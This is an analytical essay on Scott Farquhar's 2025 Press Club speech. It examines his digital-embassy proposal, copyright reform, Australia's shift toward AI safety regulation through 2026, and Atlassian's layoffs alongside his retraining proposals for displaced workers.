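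Suppose the Philippines kept a copy of its land register near Darwin. Its government would own the data and should hold the encryption keys, so that the company running the building couldn't read the records. Philippine law would determine who could see or change them. The two countries would need a treaty, and the Australian Parliament would have to pass a law to give it effect. Under that law, Australian police could not enter the room or search the servers without the Philippine government's consent. The treaty would also have to cover fires, unpaid power bills and Australian technicians who receive a court order to hand over a disk. The Philippines could sue the company under their contract if it lost data, but a police raid would lead to a dispute between the two governments, which could agree in advance to arbitration.

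A treaty between those two countries wouldn't bind a third. If the operator were American, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 would let American authorities demand data the company controlled, wherever it was stored. Keeping the encryption keys in Manila would protect against that better than a promise from the Australian government. Some customers would also have to change their own laws. Indonesia, for example, generally requires public bodies to store their data within the country. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), which introduces a shared framework for such arrangements, lists political alignment, legal clarity and technical safeguards as requirements.

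Estonia and Luxembourg have shown that the government version can work. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of ten essential databases, including its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg data centre. The agreement bars Luxembourg's authorities from searching the premises or seizing what is in them. Estonia wanted the state to keep functioning if an invasion or cyberattack disabled its computers at home. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

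Riley reported that Farquhar's examples at the Press Club were Ukrainian government data in the Netherlands and Singaporean government data in Malaysia. Ukraine did move state data abroad around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion, but the best-known transfers were an emergency evacuation to commercial cloud services. Amazon shipped in storage devices and had moved more than 10 petabytes by June 2022. Ukraine's case shows the value of a foreign backup, but a contract with a cloud company doesn't displace the law of the country where the servers are. Singaporean data in Malaysia also remains under Malaysian law unless the two governments agree otherwise.

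### From government backups to AI training

Farquhar developed the commercial version of the proposal at the Tech Council's National Tech Summit in September 2025. He had read 104 national AI plans, according to Capital Brief, and pointed out that Australia had none. Riley explained in *NewsWrap* that the proposal would let foreign providers serve the region from Australia without necessarily coming under Australian law. The aim was to persuade the largest technology companies to build data centres and "AI factories" in the country.

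Other countries have tried to attract business in this way. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign customers' national law to the data they keep in Bahraini data centres. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let AI and data companies do something similar. Both are closer to Farquhar's commercial proposal than anything Ukraine did.

| | Government backup | Commercial AI data centre |
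|---|---|---|
| Whose data | One state's own records | Data from many customers and countries |
| Which foreign law | That state's | The company's or each customer's, which may conflict |
| Effect of barring police | Protects the state's records | Could shield evidence of crimes against Australians |
| Tax at stake | Little, because the state makes no profit | Tax on the operator's Australian profits |
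| Likely disputes | Between two governments | Also with customers, rivals and people the service harms |

Riley thought the commercial version seemed "wild" and expected questions from the tax office, the online safety regulator, the Copyright Agency and the security services. Tax is a serious problem because data centres employ few people once built, so an exemption would give away much of what Australia stood to gain. Online safety is also a problem, because the eSafety Commissioner can order companies that host illegal material in Australia to remove it, and an image generator could produce such material every day, while a land register is unlikely to contain any. Australian rules could still cover services offered to Australians, but a regulator barred from the data centre would find it harder to gather evidence.

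The main security difficulty is inspection. The United States restricts who may use its most advanced chips, and Australia could hardly vouch for the users of a building its officials couldn't enter. The plan would also make Australia responsible for protecting facilities that other countries' enemies might want to attack.

Startup Daily's *Why the Tech Council's 'digital embassies' idea surrenders Australian control of AI* (2025) raised the sovereignty objection. Farquhar could answer that Australia would choose its partners and could write exceptions for serious crime into each treaty. These safeguards would reduce the danger, but each exception would also make the offer less attractive to foreign companies.

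On the day of the speech, InnovationAus' *Digital embassies and a data centre hub for SEA* (Wright, 2025) reported that digital embassies would bypass local laws such as copyright. An American company might then train a model in Sydney under American fair use, with no change to Australia's Copyright Act. Farquhar still wanted the Act amended because, in Wright's paraphrase, not every country or company would want a digital embassy. He could have added that Australian developers have no foreign home law to choose, so without copyright reform a local start-up would have to follow rules that its American competitor could avoid.

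### "Broadly fit for the AI age"

Farquhar discusses general AI regulation in one sentence of the published text. He believes current rules are "broadly fit for the AI age", and that uncertainty about future legislation is already deterring international investment. He also asks governments to remove regulatory barriers in health, education and defence. In the same speech he launched the National Security Tech Alliance, a group of 27 technology companies that wants to work with the government, so some of the businesses he represents would probably gain from easier rules in defence. His view of existing law is hard to reconcile with digital embassies, because foreign companies shouldn't need to escape Australia's rules if those rules are broadly fit.

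Investors did face uncertainty about how Australia would regulate AI. In 2024 the government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) that November, a Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation and said the list of high-risk uses should include large language models. But Farquhar's argument supports a quick decision more than it supports light regulation, because Parliament could have ended the uncertainty either by passing a clear law or by ruling one out.

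A week after the speech, the Productivity Commission's interim report took a similar position, calling for a pause on the guardrails until the government had checked existing laws for gaps. The treasurer, Chalmers, wanted a "middle path" between letting AI "rip" and turning back the clock, according to Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025). He wouldn't say whether he had dropped the idea of an AI act, which the former industry minister Ed Husic still supported. The University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute argued that Australia would miss many of AI's benefits without proactive regulation (UTS, 2025).

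On 7.30, Ferguson asked Farquhar whether anything about AI scared him. He said there were some "crazy, out there scenarios" but thought "the chances are very low", as Startup Daily reported. He gave no probability or reasons in the published exchange. Even if he is right, a low chance of a very large disaster can justify precautions, which is why governments regulate nuclear plants. His answer also leaves out the harms AI already causes.

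Toby Walsh focused on those harms at the National Press Club in February 2026. In UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), he asks what makes Australia so special that it can enjoy AI's benefits without the laws other nations are introducing. His examples include scam advertisements, chatbots that give dangerous medical advice, and "nudify" software that makes fake sexual images of women. He cited internal documents from Meta, Facebook's owner, that attributed about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue to advertisements for scams and banned goods. Walsh argues that governments waited too long to regulate social media, and that Australia's age limit proves it can act against large technology companies.

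Walsh also wants Australia to build an AI industry. He complained that Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia over five years, and Singapore fifteen times as much. His hope that Australia would move from "red dirt" to "bits and bytes" is close to Farquhar's slogan. The two disagree about whether new law would help or hinder the industry.

Public opinion is closer to Walsh's view. A 2025 survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, found that 77 per cent of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary and only 30 per cent thought existing safeguards were adequate. Few respondents probably knew the law in detail, so the survey is better evidence of distrust than of legal gaps. But distrust slows adoption, and Farquhar's economic case depends on adoption. In Minderoo's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report*, a participant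 from a philanthropic foundation called it rational for Australians to doubt that anyone was managing the risks when they saw so little regulation.

The standard reply is that existing law already applies. Consumer law covers a chatbot that misleads customers, and discrimination law covers hiring software that rejects women. Australia's medicines regulator oversees diagnostic software, which would include a skin scanner like the one Farquhar has invested in. Parliament has also passed narrow laws against particular harms, including fake sexual images and scams, two of Walsh's main examples. But most general laws apply after someone has been hurt, and usually to the business that used the AI. A clinic or a small employer can't examine a model built in California. Rules on testing before release or reporting dangerous failures would have to apply to the developer, and existing law has few such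 rules.

### From existing laws to a safety regulator

At first the government largely agreed with Farquhar. In its *National AI Plan* (2025), released in December, it promised technology that "works for people, not the other way around" and relied on existing laws to achieve this. In *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker called the decision to drop mandatory guardrails a major reversal. The government pledged nearly $30 million for an AI Safety Institute. When Ferguson asked whether the institute would have powers, Ayres said that "right now it's going to advise", and that existing regulators would act and get more powers if they needed them. The prospect of new powers left investors with some of the uncertainty Farquhar had complained about.

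In July 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards and opened an Office of AI in his department to coordinate them. New large data centres would have to pay for their grid connections and any extra water infrastructure, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Albanese also wanted "firming", meaning backup supply for when renewable output falls, because an operator could meet a yearly energy target with solar power and still draw on coal at night. He shared Farquhar's worry that trying to legislate for every risk would drive investment away, but he wanted Australia to be "much more than a data warehouse for AI products made overseas".

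Many of these standards concern buildings. The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* argued that they should also cover AI systems used in areas such as health, justice and defence, where errors can do serious harm. It added that Australia can be sovereign without building everything itself, but must know what it has to control. The Productivity Commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* welcomed national rules because they would stop a state from seizing the benefits of data centres, or avoiding the burdens, at the country's expense.

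The states agreed to the approach on 26 August, and the federal government intends to legislate in early 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). Queensland and the Northern Territory won an exemption from having to require renewable power. Anthropic's planned data centre is in Queensland, so one of the largest projects may not have to run on the green power that Farquhar promoted.

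His regional ambition did reach official policy. *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C), describes Australia as a possible "infrastructure partner for our region". But it proposes national requirements for large data centres and extra conditions for AI training, whereas digital embassies would have loosened Australian control. The consultation also covers the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

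Parliament set up its joint committee on AI on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice in October, and Senator Pocock complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked it up beforehand. The chair and deputy insisted that they were working independently, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

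The final report in November supported data centres and the training of advanced models in Australia. It also recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Industry respondents in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* welcomed the report's safeguards on foreign access to data and its call for a risk-based framework with human oversight. Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. He wanted a 5 per cent levy on data-centre revenue and a pause on approvals until strict rules were in place, according to *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper.

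According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee also backed an AI Safety Regulator, which Albanese had already raised on 10 November when he announced mandatory safety and security protections. Less than a year after choosing an institute that could only advise, the government had moved well away from Farquhar's view that existing rules were broadly adequate. Parliament has not yet passed any of these measures, so investors still don't know exactly what the new rules will require.

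## The questions at the Press Club and the press coverage

Little of the news about Farquhar in July 2025 was about AI regulation. On the morning of the speech, Atlassian announced it was cutting 150 customer-support jobs, just over 1 per cent of its staff, and early reports blamed AI for most of the cuts. Mike Cannon-Brookes, Atlassian's other co-founder and its chief executive, broke the news in a pre-recorded video. Staff then waited 15 minutes for an email saying whether they still had a job. The company immediately blocked the laptops of those who had lost theirs and promised them six months' pay, according to Micallef (2025), in *Atlassian*. Cannon-Brookes then went to the Press Club to support Farquhar.

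The ABC broadcast the event and put the recording, including the questions, on its iview service. Same-day reports quote several of Farquhar's answers but don't name the journalists who asked the questions.

### The answer on jobs

Capital Brief reported that when a journalist raised the cuts, Farquhar paused, then conceded that "there will be jobs that change across the industry as a result of this". Micallef gives the longest version of what followed but credits it to Cannon-Brookes. Capital Brief attributes the same words to Farquhar, who was taking the questions. Micallef's version is also garbled in places, but Farquhar seems to have meant that when AI makes workers more productive, employers need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He said that both companies and the nation should help employees make the transition. Every country would go through the same thing, he said, and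 he thought Australia was "well placed" because it had a "very strong social safety net" and good opportunities to retrain.

The rest of the answer is available only in paraphrase. According to Rintoul, in *Atlassian co-founder Scott Farquhar urges Australia to embrace AI*, Farquhar called such job changes natural and said that shake-ups at Atlassian happened on a "regular basis". Tan's AAP report, *Embrace AI or suffer*, paraphrases him as calling job losses inevitable and repeating that electric trains had helped the country in the long run. "Inevitable" is AAP's word, and it is stronger than anything in the direct quotations.

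Farquhar's economic argument is sound for work like programming. If AI halves the cost of writing software, customers may order more than twice as much of it, which would keep programmers busy. The argument applies poorly to customer support, because hardly anyone wants more of it. When each support worker can handle twice as many requests, the company soon needs fewer workers.

His confidence in the safety net is harder to accept. Australia's public health system covers people who lose their jobs, which is an advantage over the United States. But the main unemployment payment was about $390 a week for a single adult, one of the lowest in the developed world relative to previous earnings. The railway comparison also leaves out the pace of change. Sydney's electric trains started in 1926, and steam engines were still working elsewhere in New South Wales in the early 1970s, so most crews had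 years to adjust. According to a ministerial speech that Treasury (2025) published that September, conditions early in the Industrial Revolution were grim, and it took unions and social reforms to turn new machinery into good jobs.

Two outlets also reported that Farquhar had told the Press Club to move on from "jobs from the past". Cyber Daily's *Atlassian says Australian employees axed in mass redundancies* (2025) gives this as fact, while ITPro's *Atlassian denies AI is behind customer service job cuts* gives it only as something he "reportedly said". The phrase does not appear in the edited speech. In the closest line, Farquhar praises governments that "build for the future instead of the past", but he is talking about infrastructure. Cyber Daily also wrongly put the speech before the layoffs, and ITPro wrongly implied that he used the Press Club to tell every person to use AI daily,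 which he had said on ABC Breakfast. He may have used the phrase when answering a question, but the evidence is too weak to quote it as his.

### Whether AI replaced the support workers

Rintoul and Micallef both reported that AI would replace most of the 150 workers. A copy of the AAP story, Michael West Media's *Embrace AI or suffer*, attributed that explanation to Atlassian. AAP's own page gives only the number of jobs. Atlassian denied the explanation, saying, "These roles are not being replaced by AI." It said that improvements to its products and support tools had left it with more support staff than it needed. According to Micallef, large customers had also moved to Atlassian's cloud service, which reduced the number of complex requests.

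Atlassian could truthfully deny that an AI system took over any particular person's job even if AI had removed some of the work that justified it. In the same statement, the company said customers could now solve some problems themselves through AI in its contact form, though it insisted that the main reason for the cuts was that customers needed less help. Atlassian didn't publish figures on how many requests the AI handled, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. The timing was awkward for Farquhar, who used his smart-ring story to recommend this kind of change in customer service.

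### China, research and creators

Asked about working with China on AI, Farquhar said he was "not an expert on national security" and that these were "very nuanced conversations". He also said the United States was Australia's closest security partner and China its largest trading partner. Rintoul thought he had dismissed the concerns. A technology executive can reasonably leave security policy to others, but Farquhar had just proposed storing foreign governments' data in Australia and launched the National Security Tech Alliance. His proposal would require Australia to decide whether China could have a digital embassy, and he gave no view on that.

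Farquhar was more direct about research and development, where AAP quoted him as saying that "big businesses in Australia are falling behind". He called that spending an early sign of how innovative the country would be in the next decade or two. AAP also paraphrased him as saying that small firms and technology companies were leading the way. Official statistics support his complaint, as business spending on research fell from about 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2008–09 to about 0.9 per cent in the early 2020s, partly because mining companies cut back.

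Farquhar saw "huge opportunities" for talented creators to sell content "in a totally new way". AAP quoted no explanation of what they would sell or who would buy it. Griffith reported another remark missing from the edited speech, that a country can protect its sovereignty in AI without building large language models from scratch. Griffith doubted this, arguing that independence requires control earlier in the supply chain and that Australian systems built on American models might inherit their biases.

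### Could a support worker become an electrician?

Farquhar's practical proposal for displaced workers was to offer short Tech Trades courses. He complained that people discussed theoretical job losses while ignoring "the very real jobs that are available today", such as electrician and battery installer. In an interview with The Australian three weeks later, republished in Stockhead's *AI vs Aussie workers*, he gave the example of a call-centre worker in their mid-30s or mid-40s with a family and a mortgage. They could train on nights and weekends for six months, then start installing government-subsidised home batteries. By then he was also saying that the safety net was not enough, and that employers should be honest with staff about which jobs were disappearing.

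Home batteries were a poor example because the federal battery subsidy requires an accredited installer, who must hold an electrical licence. The licence requires a Certificate III and four years of supervised work, according to the Electrical Trades Union's *Building a Skilled and Adaptable Workforce* (2025). Farquhar's graduate could carry and mount the battery, but a licensed electrician would have to wire it.

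The four years are not entirely fixed, since NSW Government rules set an electrical fitting apprenticeship at 48 months "or until the relevant competencies are achieved". The Productivity Commission suggested in August 2025 that apprentices often match a qualified tradesperson's skills within two years. The Electrical Trades Union opposed fast-tracking, though it was replying to the commission rather than to Farquhar. It said senior apprentices do many of the same tasks as qualified electricians, but under direct supervision, which matters because electrical faults are invisible and can kill.

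The union also rejected a proposal from the Clean Energy Council, an industry group, for a separate licence covering only industrial electrical work. The proposal resembles Farquhar's argument that many jobs need only "a subset of the skills". The union objected that electricians move between industries as construction booms end, and a narrow licence would confine them to one. The Productivity Commission agreed that such a licence would make changing jobs harder. Farquhar would reply that Tech Trades are "stepping stones" to a full trade. For that to work, colleges would have to count the short course towards the full qualification, and an employer would then have to take the graduate on as an apprentice.

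Finding that employer is the hardest part. The union's secretary, Michael Wright, told a productivity inquiry that companies get about 600 applicants for each job they advertise (Garbutt-Young, *Union warns data centres poaching tradies from housing*). Those who find a place wait 12 to 18 months to start at TAFE, the public training college system. Electrical contractors described the same bottleneck in NECA's *Supplementary Submission to the Senate Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026). An apprentice costs an employer $200,000 to $250,000, more than half of it in the first two years, and data-centre builders then hire away the experienced ones. One contractor with about 20 electricians recently lost eight to better-paid work.

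Only about a third of Australia's 48,000 electrical contracting businesses employ an apprentice. If a little over half of the remaining 32,000 took one on, they would supply the 18,000 extra apprentices that the clean-energy transition is expected to need. NECA, which represents these businesses, wants data-centre owners to help pay for training, but the union explains the shortage in much the same way. Short courses would attract more applicants, but the trade already turns most applicants away.

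They make more sense for jobs that don't need a licence. TAFE NSW and Microsoft already run two intensive courses for data-centre technicians, according to the NSW Government's *Powering the digital future*. Someone who has spent years diagnosing software problems for customers would start with useful experience. But a data centre needs few permanent staff, so the number of jobs is limited.

Unions had once been open to a similar idea. The Australian Government's *ACTU and Tech Council agreement* records that the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, and Farquhar's organisation planned to bring "modern digital apprenticeships" to the 2022 jobs summit. Those apprenticeships were for technology jobs, which do not require an electrical licence. On the day of the speech, ACTU president Michele O'Neil responded to the wider argument instead, and AAP paraphrased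 her as saying that productivity mattered, but not at the expense of AI taking jobs. Five weeks later, the ACTU's *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025) called for workplace rules for AI. The federation's later response to the government's national AI plan, *AI Plan puts workers at the centre*, said workers were "tired of being told by large tech companies" about improvements in the distant future.

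### From layoffs to copyright

Several outlets focused on the layoffs that day, but the ABC led with data centres, according to defrost (2025), in *Atlassian founder*, a forum post that reproduces the start of the ABC's story. The ABC quoted Farquhar calling them a "$10 billion-plus opportunity", a figure missing from the edited text. The trade press then covered the parts most relevant to its readers. InnovationAus focused on digital embassies, Information Age opened with the short apprenticeships, and the human resources site HCAMag reported his advice to managers and a Tech Council estimate that AI could create 200,000 jobs by 2030.

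Riley was the most enthusiastic about the occasion, calling it "a remarkable thing" for senior political journalists to spend a televised hour on industry policy for software and data, when such debates in Australia usually concern cars, steel or minerals. He wanted Farquhar to speak more often, although people had begun texting him their doubts before the speech was half over. In the left-leaning Australia Institute's live blog the next day, *Final day of first sitting brings challenges on Gaza, climate*, Remeikis and Jericho (2025) summed up the address as "AI is coming, let it do good" and objected that it ignored the few billionaires who control the technology. On breakfast television, Chalmers was optimistic about AI but warned that the risks to the labour market could be "substantial".

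Copyright became the main subject of the coverage in August, after the Productivity Commission's interim report made a lobby group's request a possible policy. On 6 August, 7.30 asked Chalmers about it. He said that Australia could become a big player in data centres without necessarily making the change "that Scott is proposing", according to Treasury's transcript (2025). After Farquhar appeared on the programme, Capital Brief described his earlier speech as a plan that required "gutting" copyright protections.

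The harshest review of that appearance was Burrowes (2025), *Our new robot overlords need a better spokesman*, in the media-industry newsletter Unmade. Burrowes called it a "TV meltdown" and thought Farquhar was badly prepared for obvious questions. The criticism of his preparation was fair, and Burrowes raised an argument that Farquhar hadn't addressed, that paying for content would create new markets and encourage people to produce more of it. But "meltdown" is an exaggeration, because Farquhar gave a weak answer calmly in the quoted exchange. Burrowes also portrayed Farquhar as putting AI companies' interests first, when Farquhar had said that the benefits of the models outweighed the objections. The Guardian's opinion piece in September opposed the proposal just as strongly but was more useful, because it dealt with the legal argument about market harm.

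Farquhar was still involved in the copyright dispute in June 2026, when he told a conference that training AI in Australia under existing copyright law was "impossible". The chief executive of APRA AMCOS (2026) replied that every few months Farquhar "discovers that Australian copyright law exists".

Farquhar's plans for public services got much less attention. Reports that mentioned government APIs or AI agents for planning approvals usually did so in a line or two, and few mentioned lighter rules for health technology or the new security alliance. Most Australians would notice faster building approvals sooner than a digital embassy, but the APIs had no organised opponents and no connection to that morning's news.

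### The March 2026 cuts

On 11 March 2026 Atlassian announced a much larger cut of about 1,600 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. About 480 were in Australia (Doraisamy, 2026, *‘The right decision’: Atlassian to cut 1,600 jobs, invest savings in AI*). In a memo to staff, Cannon-Brookes said the cuts were meant to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and strengthen the company's finances (Atlassian, 2026). He denied that Atlassian's approach was to replace people with AI, but said it would be "disingenuous to pretend" that AI didn't change the skills the company needed or the number of jobs in some areas.

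That was a clear change from July 2025, but it doesn't prove the earlier denial false, because the denial was about support tools and the 2026 cuts were part of a company-wide reorganisation. Atlassian also had other reasons to save money. Its shares had lost more than half their value since January as investors worried that AI agents would make business software obsolete, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). AI was therefore affecting Atlassian's jobs in at least two ways, by changing the work and by threatening the product. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also pointed to an industry-wide slowdown after the pandemic.

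Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, because making technology was "not output-bound". Farquhar made a similar point in the hopeful part of his Press Club answer, when he said that some jobs grow when they become more productive. Atlassian's cuts show that a company can shed a tenth of its staff even when its leaders expect that growth, though one round of cuts can't refute a five-year prediction.

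Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, used Atlassian's troubles to criticise both founders' general approach to AI. In *Atlassian hits the AI wall*, he agreed that the company needed no protection from AI, but argued that Australia needed basic "rules of the road" so that the technology raised productivity instead of helping powerful firms extract more money.

Individual companies' announcements are a poor guide to the whole labour market, partly because executives may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak. Some executives also misjudge what AI can do. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank called its decision to replace 45 call-centre workers with voice bots an "error" and reversed it. The Swedish payments company Klarna had to hire people again after the quality of its AI customer service fell.

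The government's workforce agency, Jobs and Skills Australia, concluded in August 2025 that generative AI was more likely to change jobs than eliminate them. It expected office clerks, receptionists and bookkeepers to fare worst by 2050, while jobs in construction and hospitality increased. That supports Farquhar's idea of helping office workers move into practical trades, but the modelling predates the more capable AI agents of 2026, and a projection to 2050 can't show how many people have already lost work.
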